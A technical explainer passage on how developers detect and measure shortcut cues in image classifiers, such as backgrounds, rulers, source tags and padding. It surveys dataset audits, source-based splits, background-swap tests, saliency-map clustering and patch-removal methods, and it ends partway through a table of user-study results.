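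For tasks like diagnosis, where the disease affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT instead trains a separate network on the images of each class, so that differences between classes can't help a network predict the attribute. Detectability is the mutual information between the attribute and the combined predictions, H(A) − H(A | Â). Both versions adjust the scores so that attributes with different numbers of values can be compared.

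Pavlak and colleagues used a made-up attribute to show why the label has to be taken into account. They assigned it to skin images at random, but more often to malignant ones, and left the images unchanged. When the correlation with malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted the attribute well above chance. The detectability score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which was correct because the attribute had no effect on the images.

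They also added real artefacts, such as visual noise and image compression, in 36 combinations of artefact and correlation with the label. The method classed 32 as detectable. The four it missed all involved mild compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable generally did more damage when the researchers reversed the correlation in the test images. This is good evidence that the two scores measure something relevant to shortcuts, at least for artefacts that researchers add themselves.

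The developers of G-AUDIT applied it to 25,331 skin images. Year of collection, image height and image width ranked above age, sex and skin colour. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* also names these three as the highest-risk attributes. The networks received every image at 224 × 224 pixels, so they had to infer the original dimensions, presumably from traces such as distortion or sharpness.

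Image size and year are probably proxies for where the picture was taken. ICT Health describes skin images from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. One of them also regularly placed rulers in its pictures. A model could identify the clinic from the camera or the ruler, and then predict cancer from the clinic. Similarly, the 2023 study found that the source of the image was the greatest concern in HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites, ahead of skin type, rulers and ink markings.

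A ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a model could lose. To estimate this, the G-AUDIT researchers added an unmistakable artificial mark to the images and varied its utility. They trained a classifier at each level and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong class. They measured the loss in *area under the curve*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The estimated worst-case loss for the skin images was about 0.2, which would lower a model's score from 0.9 to 0.7. Random guessing scores 0.5. The estimate is an approximate upper limit, since a real cue is usually harder to detect than the mark and rarely points to the wrong class every time.

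G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it can't score a cue nobody recorded. If no one noted which pictures contain a ruler, rulers won't appear in the ranking. It also scores attributes one at a time, so several weak cues that together reveal the label may each look harmless. And it can't distinguish a spurious cue from legitimate evidence, so someone who knows the subject has to decide. Pavlak and colleagues, for example, left age, sex and lesion position out of their list of concerns because these are clinically relevant; age affects the risk of melanoma.

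### Splitting the data by source

Splitting a dataset by source, rather than at random, can make some shortcuts visible in the test score. The developer puts all images from the same site, plant, patient or camera into either the training set or the test set, so the test images come from sources that were not in the training set.

Random splits leak most obviously when a dataset contains several pictures of the same object. Suppose there are three photographs of every leaf, and each photograph has an 80% chance of going into the training set. For any test photograph, the chance that the other two are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 96% of test photographs show a leaf that the model has already seen. Repeats can be a large part of a dataset. When Pavlak and colleagues removed repeated images of the same lesion from HAM10000, 7,387 of the 10,015 images were left.

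PlantVillage also has several pictures of many leaves. Mohanty and colleagues could match 41,112 of their 54,306 images to individual leaves, and they kept all the pictures of each such leaf together in either the training set or the test set. Their best network still reached 99.35% accuracy, and 98.2% with only 20% of the images used for training. But Noyan notes that accuracy fell to 31% on pictures from other online sources.

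Splitting by leaf prevents a network from scoring well by recognising individual leaves. The network can still exploit a cue shared by a whole photography session, because different leaves from that session can end up in both the training and test sets. If the light changed between sessions, the split has to keep all photographs from a session in the same set. Noyan's eight-pixel test used a random split, so part of the 49.0% accuracy may come from matching a photograph to another picture of the same leaf.

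Leaks can also occur between collections that appear to be separate. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted leaves into healthy and diseased. It correctly classified 771 of 772 validation images, or 99.87%. An outside collection of corn leaves contained near-duplicates of the PlantVillage pictures used in training. With those removed, the classifier recognised 324 of 336 diseased leaves, or 96.4%. The outside test had no healthy leaves, so a classifier that labelled every unfamiliar picture diseased would have scored 100%.

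Splitting by source works only if each class comes from more than one source. If every picture of a disease comes from one farm, a developer can't hold out that farm and still train on the disease, so the only remedy is to collect pictures of it from other farms. Sources may also use different classes. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* could compare devices on only four shared diagnostic categories, and its external test used a single collection of smartphone pictures. With only a few sources, the result can depend heavily on which one the developer holds out, so it is safer to hold out each in turn and report the worst score as well as the average.

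### Designing the collection

Avoiding a spurious cue is easier than removing one later. Noyan recommends a principle from the statistical design of experiments, listing the nuisance factors before taking any pictures and then either controlling or randomising each one. Controlling a factor means keeping it the same for every class, for example by using one camera throughout. Randomising it means letting it vary independently of the class, for example by drawing lots for the order in which to photograph the leaves.

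Suppose someone photographs all the healthy leaves on a sunny Monday and all the diseased ones on a cloudy Tuesday. Brightness would predict the label perfectly. If the photographer mixes healthy and diseased leaves on both days, brightness barely predicts the label, and the model trains on each class in two kinds of light. Controlling the light would remove the cue too, but the training images would not cover other conditions. Control can also be incomplete. Noyan reports that PlantVillage used a single camera and plain backgrounds, but eight pixels were still enough to identify the class about half the time.

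Adding more pictures can make the problem worse. Critics of PlantVillage pointed out that a single leaf on plain paper looks nothing like a plant in a field. Some researchers responded by adding field photographs. In one well-known extension, Ferentinos increased the number of classes from 38 to 58. The extended dataset is not public, but Noyan used the published description to work out where the pictures in each class came from.

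| Source of the pictures | Number of classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field only | 18 | 31% |
| Laboratory only | 28 | 48% |
| Both | 12 | 21% |

A model that recognises a field photograph can rule out 28 of the 58 classes without examining the plant, and one that recognises a laboratory photograph can rule out 18. Ferentinos reported an accuracy of 99.53%, but nobody can tell from that figure how much the setting contributed. To avoid this fault, a developer should collect pictures of every class in each setting, in roughly the same proportions.

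Hospitals can't assign patients to clinics at random, but developers can choose which images to use. If half the pictures from a specialist clinic show cancer and only a tenth of those from a general practice do, the clinic predicts the diagnosis. Choosing images so that cancers make up the same share from each clinic removes that link, though it means leaving some pictures out. Developers would still need to check separately for rulers in the images, because if a doctor measures only suspicious lesions, a ruler can predict cancer even within a single clinic.

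## Measuring how much a trained model uses the background

To test whether a trained model has learned a suspected shortcut, a tester keeps the model fixed, changes the test images, and compares the model's answers. The usual design comes from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), which sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. The researchers then altered copies of the test images to separate each object from its background. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images of the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

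| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background alone, object's box filled with strips of background | 43.6% |
| Background alone, object's box blacked out | 34.0% |
| Background alone, object's outline blacked out | 55.8% |

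The model is now old, but researchers still use these images and comparisons in 2026.

### Removing the background or the object

A *foreground-only* test replaces the background with a plain fill. Here, replacing the original surroundings with black lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. The surroundings may have helped the model identify the object, or the black fill may itself have caused errors. A high foreground-only score shows that the model can recognize the object without a background, but not that it ignores a real one.

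The average can also hide two effects that cancel out. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* describes such a case in a Waterbirds classifier tested on 1,000 images.

| Test images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Bird only | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 84.1% |
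| Background only | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% | 61.3% |

Removing the background lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points because larger changes within the groups nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell by about nine points in the groups where the background matched the bird and rose by at least seven where it didn't. In the last row, the group scores show that the model usually gave the class that matched the scenery, although the overall accuracy of 61.3% looks like weak guessing between two classes. The masks in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) came from the classifier's own segmentation step, so the "bird only" images may include some background.

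A *background-only* test hides the object instead. A score above chance shows that the model can get some information about the class from what is left, though not necessarily from the scenery. Xiao and colleagues trained one network only on objects against black, and it still scored about 23% on background-only images, twice the rate of guessing. They attribute this to the size of the filled box, which gives some indication of the object's class. The 43.6% in the table is therefore better compared with about 23% than with the 11.1% expected from guessing.

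Training a new model on backgrounds, as in Noyan's eight-pixel test, measures how much information about the class a dataset's backgrounds contain, while testing a trained model on backgrounds measures how much of that information it can use. Xiao and colleagues did both with training sets of equal size. A network trained on backgrounds alone classified 50.3% of new backgrounds correctly, and one trained on ordinary images classified 40.5%, so the second network had evidently learned much of the available information.

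A model that can classify images from the background alone may not rely on it when the object is visible. In an example from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), a ResNet-50 classified the web in a photograph as "spider web" and the animal on it as "garden spider". When the researchers covered the spider, the model's classification of several neighbouring patches of web changed to "garden spider". Similarly, in the 2020 results, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on backgrounds alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background behind a visible object changed.

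### Swapping the background

A swap test keeps the object visible and puts it on a background from another image. If the new background comes from the same class, it still suggests the right answer. If it comes from another class, it suggests a wrong one. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference between them is a better measure of background use than either score alone:

background gap = accuracy after same-class swaps − accuracy after random-class swaps

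The gap for the ResNet-50 in the first table is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and comparing the two shows why the control matters.

| Training images | Unaltered | Same-class swap | Random-class swap | Total drop | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |

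The two networks depend on the background about equally if judged by the total drop, but the gap is more than twice as large for the network trained on nine classes. Most of the other network's drop occurred even with same-class backgrounds. Pasting probably explains much, but perhaps not all, of this same-class drop. A same-class background can still suit the object poorly, as when a dog photographed on a sofa is pasted onto a snowfield, so the gap may understate how much the model uses the background.

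The same control casts doubt on one of the paper's best-known figures, that models need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. That figure counts images that a model classified correctly in their original form but got wrong when the background was replaced with one from a random class. The model was trained on a smaller dataset, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the new background came from the same class. Pasting therefore probably caused some of the errors counted in the 35%.

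If the model labels a dog "insect" after the dog is moved onto an insect's background, it is probably using the background to choose the class. If its errors are spread over many classes, the new scene may only be making the dog harder to recognise. The researchers found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the model answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, found by searching many backgrounds, so it doesn't predict how often the model will fail in use.

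Accuracy misses changes in a model's score that are too small to alter its answer. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) therefore measures how far the score for the original answer falls when a cue is removed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) considers both answer and score changes in individual images. It counts a model as relying on the background if the model is right with a background from the same class, but swapping in one from a random class changes the answer or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. *DECAF* also reports images where the swap had almost no effect but other alterations to the background changed the answer, so a model that passes a swap test may still fail under blur or poor lighting.

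### Results for recent models

Models in use in 2026 still depend on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 of them, including vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones. All the images in this comparison were composites, so the effect of pasting should largely cancel out. Showing the object without a natural background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still picked the right class out of 1,000 for 13.3% of images, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

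The effect varies greatly between classes. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background. Average accuracy on aeroplanes was 4 points lower against clouds than against plain grey, and 51 points lower against buildings. Li then used 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing with a different background for each kind of object, and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. The other classifiers had a mean accuracy of 43.7% on this pairing, compared with 50.3% on random pairings. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

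The effect of altered backgrounds also depends on the type of classifier. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested an image generator used as a classifier, which picks the description that best helps it reconstruct the picture. Altered backgrounds reduced its accuracy far more than that of a standard vision-language model with the same text encoder.

### How masking and pasting can mislead

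Every test so far assumes that the edit changes only what the tester meant to change. Plain fills risk breaking this assumption, because few training images contain large black areas. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), covering a small part of an image could make convolutional networks give a wrong answer, regardless of which part was covered. The colour of the fill can also suggest a class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blacking out part of an image of a prairie grouse often changed the prediction to "black grouse". The 35 newer models in *How Far Is Too Far?* scored about the same on black, white and noise fills, so colour may matter less on average now. It can still affect individual classes, and trying a second fill takes little extra work.

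Hiding an object can leave its outline visible. In the first table, the model scored 34.0% with a black box over the object and 55.8% with a black silhouette. Part of that difference comes from the extra background visible around a silhouette, but the object's shape may also help the model.

In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how the hole left by cutting the animal out of an image affects background tests of models that identify individual jaguars. They divided each model's score on backgrounds alone by its score on jaguars alone. For one wildlife model, the ratio was 0.85 with the hole and 0.52 when generated vegetation filled it. Of 102 models, 12 had a ratio of at least 1 with the hole, and only 3 did with the filling. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, so leaving the hole may be good enough for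 comparing models but not for judging how much any one of them depends on the background.

A generator used to fill the hole may add something associated with the missing object. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned filling because a generator might put an insect back on a flower. Whether an outline counts as a leak depends on the task. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) treats silhouettes as a shortcut for animals identified by their markings, but not for whales identified by the outline of their tails.

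Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. Li checks whether these flaws affect a classifier by pasting each object back onto its own photograph. A classifier passes if its number of correct answers on 800 images changes by no more than eight. Six of the 20 classifiers failed on the new photographs, although the backgrounds had hardly changed. The check compares only totals, so a classifier can pass if pasting makes some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right.

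Even a clean background swap changes more than the type of scene. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares swaps between land and water scenes with swaps between scenes of the same type in 23,176 bird composites. For three vision-language models, changing the type moved the classification score 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as changing the scene within a type. Most of the movement would therefore have appeared without any change between land and water. Same-class swaps are a useful control because they include this ordinary variation between scenes as well as the damage from pasting.

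### A worked example: leaves and their backgrounds

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested a crop disease classifier on whole images, leaves alone and backgrounds alone. They used 20,638 PlantVillage images of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. After ordinary training, they trained the model further on equal parts of original images, leaves on black, and leaves on blurred noise, to reduce its use of the background. They then tested the resulting model on 3,109 images.

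| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |
| Random guessing among 15 classes | 6.67% |

They summarised the result in a *background bias coefficient*, where a value closer to 1 is meant to indicate less dependence on the background:

(98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

Molhi and colleagues interpret this as showing that leaf features account for about 76.2% of the model's predictive ability, which would leave 23.8% for the background. But removing the background instead of the leaf lowers accuracy from 98.97% to 96.62%, a relative drop of 2.4%. Neither 23.8% nor 2.4% is the background's share of the decision, because the leaf and the background carry overlapping information and either can partly substitute for the other.

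The coefficient is also not corrected for chance. A model that could only guess at random when shown backgrounds would score 0.93, not 1. Subtracting the 6.67% expected by chance from both accuracies raises the coefficient from 0.76 to 0.82. Subtracting instead the roughly 15.5% expected from always choosing the largest class raises it to 0.90, although the model's dependence on the background is the same in all three calculations.

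The background-only images may also contain information about the leaf. Molhi and colleagues acknowledge that outlines and edges can survive the masking. More seriously, they located the leaf with fixed colour thresholds, which they accept may fail on discoloured or non-green leaves. They argue that comparisons remain valid because they used the same procedure in every condition. That would be reasonable if the mask's errors were unrelated to the class, but disease discolours leaves. A brown lesion that the mask missed would remain in the "background" image, where the model could use it to make a correct diagnosis.

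Even with perfect masks, the three scores couldn't show what a model does when the leaf and background suggest different classes. A model that uses the background only when no leaf is visible and one that follows the background whenever it recognises the background could both produce the scores in the table, and so the same coefficient. If a tester put each leaf on a background from another class, the first model would still be right about 97% of the time, while the second could be wrong on roughly a quarter of the images.

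The study doesn't show that the correction helped, because it gives no leaf-only or background-only results for the model before correction. It reports only that model's ordinary test accuracy, as 99.13% in the text and 99.58% in a table. The uncorrected model might have scored 60% on backgrounds alone, or the same 23.58% as the corrected model. The corrected model had also trained on leaves against black, so its 96.62% on similar test images is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar backgrounds. Testing both models on the same three sets of images, and then on images with backgrounds swapped between classes, would provide most of the missing evidence.

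### Deciding when to act

Both kinds of swap use the same objects, so a tester can compare the results object by object. Suppose that of *n* objects, the model classifies *b* correctly only with the same-class background and *c* correctly only with the other-class background. The accuracy gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is roughly √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. With 500 objects, *b* = 40 and *c* = 10, the gap is 6 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation assumes that the objects are independent, and several photographs of the same leaf would not be.

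If 5% of the images a model processes in use have mismatched backgrounds, a 14.3-point gap lowers average accuracy by only about 0.7 points, but the whole loss occurs on that 5%. No standard threshold separates safe gaps from unsafe ones. The table gives suggestions for when to take the next step. Results should be broken down by class and group wherever there are enough images.

| Test | What it needs | Result that should prompt action |
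|---|---|---|
| Foreground only | Masks and at least two kinds of fill | Accuracy drops sharply with every fill, or rises in any group: run both kinds of swap |
| Background only | Masks that hide the outline, and a floor that allows for object size | Accuracy is clearly above the floor: run both kinds of swap before retraining |
| Object pasted back onto its own photograph | Masks and the same pasting method as the swaps | Correct answers change by more than about 1% of the images: improve the masks or pasting first |
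| Background swapped within a class | Several backgrounds from each class | Accuracy drops well below that on unaltered images: check the pasting, then look for different kinds of scene within the class |
| Background swapped between classes | The same objects, and the class each new background came from | Accuracy is lower than after same-class swaps by more than sampling error, especially if the wrong answers match the new background: repair the data or the training |

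## Searching for cues nobody suspected

A background swap can show that a model depends on something outside the object, but not which cue it uses. It also misses cues that stay with the object, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. To find a cue that nobody has thought of, developers look for patterns in what drives the model's answers, or in the images it gets wrong. These searches produce only candidate cues, which developers then need to test.

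### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows which pixels influenced a model's decision, according to some attribution method. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method that works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer contains many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid (14 × 14 cells in some common networks) that records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

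Grad-CAM first works out how much the score for a chosen class would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. Averaging this over the grid gives each feature map A a weight α. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

saliency map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a network has three feature maps, and someone asks why it labelled a picture "horse". The numbers here are invented.

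| Pattern | Where it appears, and how strongly | Weight for "horse" | Value on the saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | Top right, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lettering | Bottom left, 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Wheels | Top left, 2 | −1.0 | 0 (from −2.0) |

When enlarged and laid over the photograph, the map is brightest at the bottom left, over the lettering. A person would normally take brightness on the horse as reassuring and brightness elsewhere as a sign of a shortcut. But the map shows only where the influence came from, so a bright patch on a leaf could mean that the network responded to a lesion, the leaf's outline or the colour of the light.

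Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to examine a classifier that told doctors from nurses. They had trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and its test accuracy was only 82%. The maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, and the model misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers needed these errors and counts, as well as the maps, to identify the cue as gender. They then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained model scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

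A map can also be wrong about which regions matter. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how the network's scores changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Maps from three other methods had correlations between 0.168 and 0.220. This agreement is weak, even allowing that covering patches is an imperfect standard because the cover itself can affect the network's scores.

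### Clustering the maps

Reading maps one by one is slow, and a person may see too few to notice a pattern. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts the maps automatically.

It starts by computing a saliency map for every image of interest using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels by working backwards through the layers. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The pixel scores add up to the original output score.

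The analysis then shrinks the maps to a common small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. This technique also produces a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, in which a large jump indicates well-separated clusters. A person can then inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps.

The best-known result concerns horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of copyright text near the edge. The researchers first noticed the tag in individual maps for an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image. Clustering then recovered it without being told what to look for. It found four groups of horse pictures, in which the model relied on:

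- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag in a wide picture

Cutting the tag out of horse pictures significantly weakened the classifier's response, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the response of a neural network trained for the same task.

A second case is better evidence for clustering, because the horse tag had already turned up in individual maps. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but the clusters for aeroplanes revealed it. The researchers then changed the type of padding, which strongly affected the network's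 output. Nobody could have found this cue by inspecting the original photographs, because the researchers added the padding when they prepared the photographs for the network.

Tags and padding are easy to cluster because they appear in predictable places. The method split the horse tag into two clusters according to the shape of the picture, so a cue that could appear anywhere might be spread over many clusters. Rare cues are also difficult to find this way. A 2026 comparison (see "Judging whether a repair has worked") found that clustering worked poorly for rare groups.

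### Inspecting the features behind each class

A developer can also look for cues in the numbers a network computes just before its final answer. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, looking for *harmful* features, meaning those that can trigger a class on their own when the object is absent.

Their network described each image with 2,048 numbers and multiplied each by a weight to get the score for a class. For the training images of one class, the researchers applied principal component analysis to these weighted numbers. This finds the combinations that vary most from one image to another, so it can separate hummingbirds at a feeder from hummingbirds in flight. The score for class *k* is then a sum of contributions from the components, plus a constant:

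score for class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximize that component's contribution. With an ordinary network this would produce meaningless noise, so they used one trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

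A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and Grad-CAM maps for all six images. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the maps were mostly bright outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. After a second person checked them, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

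For hummingbirds, one of these features was a bird feeder, which was fully visible in about 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Others were graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and water jets for fireboats. The number of features found depends heavily on the criteria. An earlier search, which examined single neurons and did not require the features to be harmful, listed 630 features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder.

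To test the features, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for ones that showed a feature without the object. Several classifiers labelled photographs of feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, sometimes even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. The photographs were unedited, so pasting or masking can't explain the errors.

The researchers then collected 75 such images for each of 100 features and measured the area under the curve. For hummingbirds, this is how often a real hummingbird picture gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a picture of only the feeder.

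| Model | Main training data | Mean area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.921 |

Even for the last model, the picture without the object scored higher in about 8% of comparisons. This rate may not reflect ordinary use, because the test set is deliberately difficult. The researchers kept an image only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong. The set is especially hard for the first model, which they used both to find the images and as one of the four classifiers.

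They also removed the spurious components' positive contributions from the class scores. This raised the first model's mean from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The components therefore caused much of the effect, though evidently not all of it.

### Grouping the errors

Another approach starts from the classifier's mistakes. A developer runs the classifier on labelled images not used in training, then uses a vision-language model to convert each misclassified image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar numbers, so a clustering algorithm can group them. The vision-language model then describes what the images in each group have in common, such as "animals photographed at night".

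That description still needs a statistical check. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and 60 of the images match the description. If it misclassifies 24 of those 60, its error rate on them is 40%, compared with 8% (76 of 940) on the rest. The developer should repeat the comparison on new images, because a search through many descriptions will find some that are linked to errors only by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten out of 200 irrelevant descriptions would pass.

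Researchers disagree about how well the clustering step works. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of image generators, argues that the groups are often incoherent and hard to interpret. It adds that a fixed test set may not cover every condition and makes it hard to isolate the exact cause of a failure, because pictures taken at night, for example, may also be blurred. *GH-ESD* (2025) considers existing methods effective for classifying whole images but inadequate for detecting or outlining individual objects. For those tasks it reverses the order. A language model first proposes possible causes of failure, a vision-language model finds the objects that match each one, and a statistical test checks whether errors follow the proposed pattern.

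*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models themselves. It generates captions for images and uses a language model to turn the captions into candidate cues, without labelled groups or manual inspection. It often outperformed other methods at finding features that predict which images a model retrieves. The three studies address different kinds of model, so they do not show which method would work best for an ordinary classifier.

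A more basic limitation of error grouping is that it can only find shortcuts that cause errors. If every picture of a disease in the test set has a hospital tag and no other picture does, a model that relies on the tag makes no mistakes. Clustering saliency maps could still reveal the tag because it also uses images the model classified correctly. Error grouping works better on images from a new site, where the cue is less likely to predict the label.

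### Removing one patch at a time

A *vision transformer* is an image model that divides a picture into patches and processes them as a list of units called tokens. It can process a shorter list, so a tester can delete a patch instead of painting over it, which avoids the main problem with black or grey fills. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to look for cues outside the object.

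Their models divided each image into 196 patches. The method removes one patch at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

influence of a patch = confidence with all patches − confidence without that patch

It then divides the largest influence outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second version of the score compares the average influence outside the box with the average inside it.

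The researchers applied the method to three models with the same architecture but different training. On 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly, the mean ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, which learned its features without labels. On images that at least one model got wrong, the means were 0.94 and 0.83. High scores led the researchers to watermarks, and to sports pictures where the model relied more on the players than on the ball.

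A high ratio does not always mean a shortcut. The space bar was among the highest-scoring classes, but the rest of the keyboard, which lies outside its box, is reasonable evidence for it. Small objects also tend to get high ratios by chance. If 10 patches lie inside the box and 186 outside, the largest of the 186 values will tend to be higher even if influence is spread at random. The method can also miss cues. If a watermark covers several patches, the model may still recognise it when one of them is removed.

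Kang and colleagues trained three transformers to classify breast masses in mammograms. The influential patches were in the breast tissue in images with low scores, but some were outside the breast, for example in chest fat, in images with high scores. This is a plausible warning sign, but they show only a few example images and did not count how often it happened or test whether the diagnosis would change.

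Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against cues known to be spurious, but they did compare them with a method that adds noise inside or outside the object. The two methods agreed on whether an image was suspicious in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the score. Agreement with scores based on Grad-CAM was much weaker, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.33. Developers using different methods could therefore select quite different images to inspect.

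### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raised the main objection to using such methods for discovery. They argued that success stories often involve a cue the researchers already suspected. To test this, they trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

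To test whether a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the affected class. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They therefore knew which models were faulty before looking at any explanation.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps, produced by four methods that did not include Grad-CAM. The second, TCAV, measured how strongly a class score responded to a concept, such as a tag, for which the user supplied example images. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a particular prediction.

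Each map was scored by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue. As a rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays that contained the cue.

| Saliency method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, normal model | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
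| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also, to a considerable extent, when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods clearly indicated the blur, even on images that contained it.

Users who don't know about the cue may examine only images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal models on such images, and concluded that the maps did not reliably reveal the fault. For the hospital tag in hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps from the two models differed. But someone checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with, so they wouldn't know the maps were unusual.

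The other explanation methods also required the user to suspect the cue already. TCAV detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not indicate a problem. Ranking the training images could reveal the tag only if the user happened to start from an image with one.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty model.

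| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
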